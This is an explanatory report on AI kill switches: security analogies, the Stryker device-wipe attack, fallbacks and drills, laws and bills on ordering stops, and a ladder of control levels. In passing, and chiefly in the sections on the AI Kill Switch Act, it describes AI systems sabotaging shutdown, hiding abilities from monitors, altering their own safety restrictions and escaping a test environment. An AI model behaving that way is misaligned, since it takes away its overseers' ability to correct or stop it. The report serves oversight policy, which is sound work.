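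The article's example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while letting the police listen in with authorisation. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) explains how it worked. Two chips agreed on a secret key for each conversation. Each also sent a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two agencies each held half of the second key. Police with a wiretap could ask for both halves, decrypt the copy and use it to decrypt the conversation.

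To stop users from leaving out the police's copy of the key, the receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a data field that passed a check. But the check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a computer could produce a passing field by trying about 65,000 random ones. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption while sending a copy of the key that was useless to the police.

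By Blaze's own account, this flaw let users shut the government out but gave outsiders no way to listen in, although CyberScoop describes it as one that let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the government's reply at the time, quotes Blaze's draft on what the flaw allowed. It also notes that finding a fake field took 28 minutes, far too long a wait when setting up a phone call.

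The equivalent for AI would be an operator who makes a system look as if it has a working off switch when it doesn't. In the test, this lowers *q*, the chance that the switch works, and leaves *a* unchanged. Another objection that Blaze recalls from 1993 better supports CyberScoop's argument. Critics asked how the government would protect its database of keys. Anyone who stole it could have decrypted conversations on every Clipper device they tapped. A central store of keys for stopping AI systems would be just as attractive to a thief.

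CyberScoop acknowledges that the comparison with the Clipper Chip has limits, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while an off switch threatens the availability of a service. A spy with stolen Clipper keys could have listened unnoticed for years. People notice an outage quickly, and the operator can start restoring the service, but an outage at a water plant could hurt people before service resumes.

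### What a legal duty would add

Supporters of a switch can reply that companies already have these controls over the models they host. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, although no law required it to have an off switch. An attacker who broke into a host's administrative systems might already be able to withdraw models the same way.

The bill before the U.S. Congress would leave the controls with the company. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use them but would get no direct access, so CyberScoop's description of the bill as a new backdoor is too strong for hosted models. When the company carried out an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights so it could restart the model later.

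The risk a legal duty adds depends partly on who else can use the switch. Under the bill, an attacker could try to forge a government order, but the company could check it by phoning a known official. A direct government connection to every host would be far more dangerous, because one stolen account could stop every company's models.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are already asking AI vendors for shutdown rights in their contracts. If a customer's switch stops only that customer's use of the model, an attacker who takes it over can't interrupt anyone else's service.

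The risk also depends on how many systems share one switch. Suppose the imaginary fleet operates in ten cities and its owner gives each city a separate switch. An attacker who takes over one switch can halt only 1,000 cars, but there are ten switches to attack. If each switch has a 1% chance of hostile use, and that use would cause a tenth of the original loss, the expected loss is still $30 million a year.

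Separate switches reduce the expected loss only if damage grows faster than the number of cars, or if a single switch attracts more attackers. Both seem likely, because the same repair staff might have to deal with every city at once, and a criminal demanding a ransom would prefer to hold the whole fleet. But stopping the whole fleet in a genuine emergency would require all ten switches to work.

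### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Microsoft Intune against the devices of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker's administrators used Intune to manage the company's phones and computers. It can also erase them remotely, which is useful if someone loses a laptop.

TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with full powers. They then erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. The attackers, a group called Handala, claimed more than 200,000. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites an employee who said that people with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had those phones erased too.

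The number of devices is uncertain, but the method is better established. A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) cited it in a warning about the misuse of legitimate device-management software. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) initially reported no malicious software, then disclosed on 23 March that the attackers had run a malicious file to hide their activity. The file couldn't spread to other systems.

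The attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients had to wait for surgery because their personalised implants arrived late. Stryker announced that it had fully restored its operations by 10 April (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*), so it took about a month to recover from a few hours of commands.

A company could use the same kind of tool as the one at Stryker to turn off AI software on its staff's devices, although no AI system needed stopping there. An attacker could do much less damage with a command that only suspends a program than with one that erases the device, because the owner could reverse the suspension.

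CISA also recommends that a second administrator approve high-impact actions such as erasing devices. If two accounts each had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.04%. But Stryker's attackers reportedly created their own administrator account, so they might have been able to approve their own request. The second approval has to come from an account that the first can't create or control. Waiting for that approval also delays a stop that is really needed, so a company could let one person pause a single agent but require two to stop every agent it runs.

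### Fallbacks

A *fallback* is the older model, simpler system or human procedure that takes over when an AI system is stopped. Stryker had fallbacks for some of its work. Sales staff took orders by hand where they could. Hospitals could plan some knee operations directly on Stryker's surgical robot, without connecting to the company. Some of its operating-theatre devices could work without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, but without live notifications or a link to patients' records. Taking orders by hand couldn't make up for a personalised implant that hadn't arrived, though.

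Under a proposal called *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to have a weaker but more trustworthy model ready before an emergency. Suppose a bank uses a company's newest model to watch for break-ins, and the company learns that copies of the model are secretly planning a cyberattack together. The company sends the bank's requests to an older model, with instructions adapted for it, and the bank brings in extra security staff to catch what the older model misses. Once the company has fixed the new model, it switches the bank back. The closest precedent is the requirement that hospitals have backup power.

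The older model might not be good enough for the job, and it isn't necessarily safer because it is weaker. If the developer trained both models in similar ways, they may share the fault. The older model also needs enough computing power to handle everyone's requests at once. If the emergency affects the whole company, customers need a model from another provider or a procedure that uses no AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider a rule that companies must be able to move work that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but the Act itself doesn't require these fallbacks. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

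Businesses and hospitals can prepare without waiting for a rule. Guccione recommends an inventory of the important processes that use AI, the provider behind each, and the data and systems connected to it. For each process, the organisation has to choose a replacement, decide who may switch to it, and work out how long the process can wait. A hospital can type its discharge letters by hand the next day, but it needs a faster replacement for AI that sorts scans by urgency, because a patient with a bleeding brain can't wait that long.

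A manual fallback also needs enough people. Suppose the hospital takes 600 scans a day and a doctor can sort 30 an hour, so sorting them all takes 20 hours of doctors' time. If doctors have only eight hours for this, 360 scans a day go unsorted, and the hospital needs more doctors or a simpler program that picks out the most urgent cases.

Good fallbacks also make false stops cheaper. If a fallback cut the cost of each false stop from $10,000 to $2,000 for the imaginary text tool, the switch would still be worthwhile with almost nine false stops a year.

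### Testing the plan with a drill

A drill can reveal a shortage of staff before an emergency does. The hospital could hide the AI's results from one department for a day and have doctors sort the scans themselves. A supervisor would still see the results and could step in if the doctors missed an urgent case. The hospital would record how long the changeover took, how many scans were waiting at the end of the day, and how many urgent ones the doctors missed.

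That drill tests only the fallback, so the hospital also needs to turn off the AI system itself, perhaps starting with a test copy. It should check that every connected program stops, that the fallback starts, and that the system restarts without losing or repeating work. Later drills could take place at night or without warning, and one could include a forged stop order to test whether staff check who sent it.

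Repeated drills also give a rough estimate of q. If a switch works in 20 independent drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Many organisations have less evidence than that. ITPro reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

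## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

A hospital can turn off its own AI system without asking anyone. Whether a government can order the system's maker to turn it off depends on the country and the kind of system. No law in force or major bill covers every AI system.

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four let someone suspend a service, block illegal content, revoke a licence or order a company to end a violation. None of the forty sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

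The total of forty includes thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots, which makes binding rules look slightly rarer than they are. If these laws counted as one, the result would be seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now use AI. Texas, for example, must suspend, revoke or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if it isn't safe to operate. Governments therefore have more ways to stop AI than the survey counts, but these apply only to particular uses.

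| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What it provides for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A built-in stop button or similar procedure | Enacted in 2024 |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users of automated information services | Emergency shutdown at an agency's request, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
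| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers of a system in a serious incident | Suspension or recall, by the company or on official orders | In force since March 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Providers of those services | Limiting or stopping the service after finding a major security threat | In force since July 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Licensees who change a system so that it can't label its output as AI-made | Loss of the licence within 96 hours | In force since August 2026 |
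| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large commercial operators of hosted AI systems | Shutdown capability and emergency government orders | In a House subcommittee |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models, and some operators of computing clusters | Capability for a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Under Korean law, the head of any central government agency may order a stop, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency has the job of preparing for one. Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the company must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

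California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model.

### The European stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, education and lending. The person who oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", though the Act doesn't define a safe state. A chatbot that only drafts emails normally isn't high-risk, so the article doesn't require it to have a stop button.

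Suppose a software company sells employers a system that ranks job applicants. The company, as the provider, must build the stop function and explain it in the instructions. An employer's staff can use the stop function, and the employer must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system is a risk even when used as instructed. If the system breaks the Act's rules, a national authority can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. According to Perez, however, no public authority has power over the stop function itself.

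The duty can also move to a company that is less able to carry it out. An employer that puts its own name on the ranking system generally becomes the provider in law, even if the software company still runs the model on its servers. The software company then owes the employer information and technical help, but mainly so that the employer can show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The European Commission has a separate power over *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power would be the Commission's nearest equivalent to the American order of June 2026, though it has no emergency procedure.

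The AI Act became law in 2024, and its original timetable applied most high-risk duties, including Article 14's requirement for a stop button or similar procedure, from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027 for systems such as the one that ranks applicants, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as factory machinery.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

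The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, according to Perez. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, this would not be a single government button that could turn off any AI system. The text that Representative Lieu published, dated ten days before the bill reached the U.S. Congress, applies to a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

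- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing.
- It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Nikki Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, so an ordinary business that uses AI needn't worry about the bill.

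The revenue test could also exempt some of the most powerful models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If officials treated each model as a separate technology, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, and those first months are when its developer and users know least about it. A model that a company uses only internally would also be exempt, because the company doesn't offer it to anyone else. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close these gaps when updating the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

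The bill is vague about open-weight models. It would not cover a company that only publishes weights and offers no hosted service or similar access. It might cover a company that does both, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the company earned enough. Such a company could stop the model on its own servers but not on anyone else's, and the bill doesn't specify whether that would comply. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would only have to consider how companies make weights available. A strict rule could in effect ban large companies from publishing their best models, while a lenient one would not apply to downloaded copies.

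A covered company would need to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power or disabling one ability.

### When the government could give an order

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary could order a stop after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a *covered incident* had occurred. The definition includes four kinds of event:

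- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

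Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a shopping agent that keeps buying a cheaper brand of coffee than its operator wanted. The company would have 15 days to report it, and the Secretary could issue an order, which would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The definition is also too narrow in places. Ted Lieu's office said the bill would address the problems behind both the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the July attack on Hugging Face, but the text might not apply to either event. The June dispute was about a jailbreak, and nobody had shown that Fable 5 had pursued a goal of its own or caused the required damage. The Secretary couldn't fix this because the power to update definitions doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident.

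The July attack began during a test of hacking skills, and the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as requiring a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended once OpenAI's agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still in structured testing, which the bill doesn't define. Lieu and Moran could settle this by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

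The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident. If a company discovered on Monday that its model was likely to attack a power grid on Friday, the government couldn't order a stop unless the model had already done something that counted as an incident, such as hiding its plan.

### Appeals and fines

A company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the system's weights and activity records, notify users where possible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had acted. The Secretary would then have to verify this, for example through an inspection, and report to Congress.

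The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore go a week with its model turned off and then be refused without being given a reason. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

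Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times that. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue would earn $137 million a day and might be able to afford the fine. But the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

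These rules let a company challenge an order, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for turning the system back on. An order based on a mistake could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

### Other proposals, and where they stand

The House referred the AI Kill Switch Act to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. In September, The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the bill as stalled. It hadn't become law by early December, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

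Feldgoise and colleagues list two other federal proposals to require kill switches, S. 5417 in the Senate and a bill from Representative Kean. Support comes from both parties, although USA Today reported in September that some Senate Republicans were opposed. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much broader bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban would try to prevent dangerous systems from existing, so it wouldn't replace a procedure for stopping those already in use.

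In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to halt a large model, its training and every altered version they controlled. They would also have had to write down in advance when they would do this, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express. The order doesn't require any company to build a switch.

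In the UK, an MP proposed adding an emergency power to forthcoming legislation in case a superintelligent system escaped human control. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. British ministers have export-control powers under a 2002 law, but Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that these are meant to keep risky technology from leaving the country, so they may be little use against a British company's system running in Britain.

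### The legal basis of the June order

The US government never published its June order to Anthropic or the legal reasoning behind it. Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for certain exports. The department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

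Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the power as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has usually applied it to sales to particular customers, and extending it to every foreigner was unprecedented. The public dispute over Fable 5 was also about hacking, which doesn't fit the description of weapons development well, although the unpublished letter may have given other grounds.

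A further difficulty is that a hosted model never leaves its owner's servers. Rozenshtein considers what the government could have treated as the export:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of controlled technology, but ordinary users never receive them. The order would have applied only to foreign employees with access to them, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.
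- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled information. But this would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers.
- **Any use of the model.** This matches what Anthropic says the government ordered, but US export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January, the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't go that far.

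The order therefore had a plausible legal basis for some restrictions and a much weaker one for the restriction Anthropic described. The government lifted the controls before anyone settled the legal questions.

The government has also slowed a release without ordering it. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful models before release, but it expressly did not authorise compulsory approval.

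### Whether the government should have this power

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the law to require the largest companies to keep a working off switch and to let the government order its use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Ted Lieu's office, urges Congress to act before a crisis forces it to. Some people in the industry are also open to rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September that society might eventually want rules about kill switches, according to USA Today.

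The best reason for letting governments order a stop is that a company may be slow to stop a product it profits from. Perez adds that the developer usually knows most about what a model can do, designs the tests and interprets the results. An outside authority might have stopped OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June, but only if it had known about the alarm. No one outside OpenAI had a legal right to that information in time. The power to order a stop is therefore useful only if whoever holds it can also get evidence quickly.

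Opponents doubt that the government could act fast enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately. Under the bill, one official has to consult two others before deciding, whereas OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes. Thierer also fears that companies would do only what the law required instead of competing to be safer. That could happen if the government accepted a written shutdown plan as proof of safety, but it would be less likely if companies had to show in drills that the plan worked.

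The Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by law professors Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, begins with an imaginary AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. They consider such scenarios good science fiction but a bad guide to policy. In their example, an order to the company would achieve little because its staff are locked out. The government would need to order someone else to act, such as the data centre's operator, but the AI Kill Switch Act would allow that only if the operator was also a covered company.

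Officials could also abuse this power by using it to punish a company, but rejecting the bill wouldn't remove that danger. In June the government used an unpublished letter to get two models withdrawn, under a law that doesn't mention AI models. Congress would protect companies better by defining when officials may order a stop and preventing them from using export controls to avoid those limits. The AI Kill Switch Act defines when officials may order a stop, though imperfectly, but leaves export controls unchanged.

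Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Neither the June order nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires an outside assessment first.

### What an order should specify

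In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Perez proposes an emergency power with rules for all three and for how a stop ends. The table compares Perez's proposal with the June order and the AI Kill Switch Act.

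| Question | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | The agency that oversees the AI system |
| Who has to act? | Anthropic | The company that operates the system | Computing providers, model hosts and services that connect agents to tools |
| What justifies it? | An unpublished national security finding | A covered incident that has already occurred | Serious and imminent harm |
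| Who learns the reasons? | Anthropic, in part | Congress, in a report | Everyone who receives the order |
| When does it end? | When the government lifts it | No time limit | After a short period, unless the agency shows again that it is necessary |
| What allows a restart? | Talks between the company and officials | Not specified | Conditions in the order, and a named person or body to certify them |

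The power to give orders to several companies is important for stopping agents, because an agent's operator may control only part of what the agent uses. Without that power, responders depend on the companies' goodwill. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker worm, which spread across the internet from 2008. One participant later recalled that the group couldn't force any member to do anything, because that member would leave. A company that profits from hosting a dangerous agent might never join such a group.

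A time limit would make the government justify a long stop. If an order expired after seven days, for example, officials would need fresh evidence of danger to renew it. Otherwise, the company could restart without having to win a court case. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the government would have had to justify renewing them twice. Some evidence, such as a working jailbreak, may be too dangerous to publish, but officials could show it to a judge in private.

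Restart conditions also have to be specific enough to test. For Fable 5, the order could have required a filter that blocked Amazon's technique at least 99% of the time, and required testers who worked for neither Anthropic nor Amazon to certify it. If the testers tried about 300 independent variations and the filter blocked them all, they could be 95% confident that it met the standard. Anthropic would have known on the first day what it had to build, and its customers could have followed its progress.

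## Matching the control level to the capability

An order to stop an AI system works only if somebody has the means to stop it. Suspending an account may be enough for a misused chatbot, but it won't bring a driverless car safely to the kerb. Each system therefore needs a suitable *control level*, meaning the strength of its stopping arrangements, from account suspension to independent hardware.

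### What past incidents lacked

The best evidence that AI systems' needs differ comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. For each of the other 1,400, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements, mostly by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

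Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 had no stop. In some of these, a company later withdrew the system, but Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. Automatic technical cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

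In 340 of the unstopped incidents, someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a way to stop the system could have existed but didn't, because nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
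| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others. It covers systems that act over several steps with little supervision, including driverless cars and software agents.

American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, after critics had documented its errors. A court could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. By contrast, no regulator, however powerful, could have helped in the last seconds before a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in 2016. The car's cameras hadn't distinguished the trailer from a bright sky, and the car needed technology that could recognise the trailer and brake.

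The legal half of the finding is weaker than the table suggests. Under one coding rule, AI-generated content spread through platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, although no reliable technology exists to screen it in advance. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

The rule only added cases to the legal column, so it can't explain the result for machines and agents. But that result is based on few incidents, and 18 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical row involved chatbots, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. The two models also disagreed about feasibility in 40% of all incidents. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

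Agentic systems were not stopped in 82 of the 120 incidents that involved them. In 47 of those 82, someone had a usable stop and didn't use it, so better technology alone wouldn't have stopped most of these systems. Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in this group, so 47 may be too high. Still, a control level has to include a person or an automatic rule that will use the switch.

### How existing schemes grade systems

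The EU's AI Act has four risk classes: it bans uses such as social scoring, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, requires some transparency from limited-risk systems such as chatbots, and sets no rules for spam filters, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* explains. A delay to the high-risk duties, including the stop button, took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms that these duties will start in December 2027 and August 2028.

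These classes reflect what people use a system for, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to stop. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an employer can switch it off for a week and have staff read the applications instead. A coding agent normally isn't high-risk, yet it can delete a customer database in seconds.

Industrial safety engineers grade the stop itself by how reliable it must be. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems*, a guide from an industrial gas supplier, distinguishes a safety function, such as shutting a fuel valve when pressure rises, from its *safety integrity level* (SIL), which determines how often it may fail. The main international standard, IEC 61508, has four such levels, and the ILO Encyclopaedia explains that each corresponds to a target failure rate. The table gives the targets for a function that operates only in an emergency, along with how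 many successful tests in a row would give 95% confidence that the function meets the minimum for each level.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Successful tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 30,000 |

At one test a week, it would take 58 years to demonstrate SIL 3 this way, so engineers also test individual parts and analyse how the design could fail. A company can test a software switch thousands of times in a day, but if every test uses the same server, the company still won't know whether the switch works on a reseller's servers or during a network failure.

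Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by asking how bad an accident would be, how likely it is, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it, according to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The car industry uses a similar scheme based on severity, exposure and *controllability*, meaning whether someone can prevent the harm after a fault. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that automation pushes some systems into higher levels because the driver is less available to help. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the same approach to AI. A system that only assists normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, but a driverless car does need one.

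*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 also advises against using AI in safety functions at SIL 2 or above, because AI is hard to predict and verify. An AI system can run a machine that needs a very reliable stop, but simpler equipment should carry out the stop.

Neither scheme deals directly with software that acts faster than people can supervise it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a hypothetical AI company whose staff use coding agents. One resulting requirement is that the company must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the agent completes it. In terms of stop time,

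stop time < time until serious harm

If the company can't meet this requirement, it has to slow the agent or hold back its output. For harm that builds up with each action,

fastest safe rate = number of bad actions the company could tolerate / stop time

Carlucci and colleagues also require safeguards to match a model's actual abilities at all times, and they forbid relying on the model in any way that would prevent a safe shutdown. They worked from public documents about several companies and didn't rank the dangers they found, so their requirements set a minimum for everyone but don't establish which systems need the strongest switches.

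### Six questions to ask about any system

These schemes between them suggest six questions:

1. How bad can the harm be? A clumsy email is embarrassing, while a chemical leak can kill.
2. How fast does it come? Staff can discuss a biased hiring program for a day, but not a car heading for a pedestrian.
3. Can anyone undo it? A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a password.
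4. How many people or devices does it reach? One faulty update can affect millions of phones at once.
5. Is stopping itself dangerous? A machine needs a safe state, which may not be "off".
6. Could the system evade a stop? An agent might have copies elsewhere or access to its own controls.

Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because one severe answer can be enough to require a stronger switch. For example, an AI-controlled insulin pump affects only one patient and cannot copy itself, but an abrupt stop could kill that patient.

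The fifth question matters even in the worst emergencies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes advice from the US standards institute NIST that if a system is causing severe harm, deployment should cease "in a safe manner".

Perez proposes that designers delay the irreversible effects of certain instructions so that a slow off switch has time to work. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before settling it, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and an email service could wait before sending a message. Perez would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

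### A ladder of control levels

The five levels below combine these schemes with off switches that companies already use or researchers have proposed. No regulator or standards body has adopted the levels.

| Control level | When a system needs it | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account suspension | Harm is mild, slow and easy to correct | A test account loses access when staff suspend it |
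| 2. Tested company-wide shutdown | One fault could affect many people | Regular drills, with test requests to every service and reseller and a measured stop time |
| 3. Automatic pause with credential revocation | Harm could come before staff decide, or nobody could undo it | Tests on busy agents, with checks that their helper programs and passwords stop working too |
| 4. Local stop to a safe state, without the AI or the network | The system controls equipment that could hurt someone | Physical tests with the network unplugged and the AI disabled, plus a reliability target |
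| 5. Independent hardware or infrastructure control, with outside authority | Harm could be catastrophic, and the system or its operator might defeat the other stops | A joint exercise in which an outside body orders the stop and the developer can't block it |

A system usually needs the control levels below its own as well. A driverless fleet, for example, needs a local stop in each car as well as a way to recall the whole fleet. A hosted model can skip the local stop, which makes sense only for equipment.

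More control isn't always better. For a message-drafting tool, outside control would fail the cost test even if it worked perfectly.

Proof is often missing even at the second level. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft requires developers to build a way to stop a running model. Microsoft comes closest by asking developers to describe how they would undo a release or turn off a feature, and how long the change would take to reach every device or server that uses it. A drill could test that figure.

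### Eight systems on the ladder

| System | Main reasons | Control level |
|---|---|---|
| Message-drafting tool | A person checks each draft and can easily write without it | Account suspension |
| Customer chatbot | A wrong answer can reach thousands of customers, but staff can correct most mistakes | Company-wide shutdown |
| Coding agent | It acts in seconds and may leak secrets that nobody can recover | Automatic pause |
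| Trading agent | Losses can build up within a minute, and completed trades are hard to reverse | Automatic pause |
| Phone's built-in model | It runs on millions of devices, but each copy can do little by itself | Company-wide shutdown |
| Driverless fleet | A car can kill in a second, and stopping in traffic is dangerous | Local stop |
| Plant controller | An error can cause an explosion, and so can a badly ordered shutdown | Local stop |
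| Frontier hosted model | It could help cause a catastrophe and might interfere with its own shutdown | Outside control |

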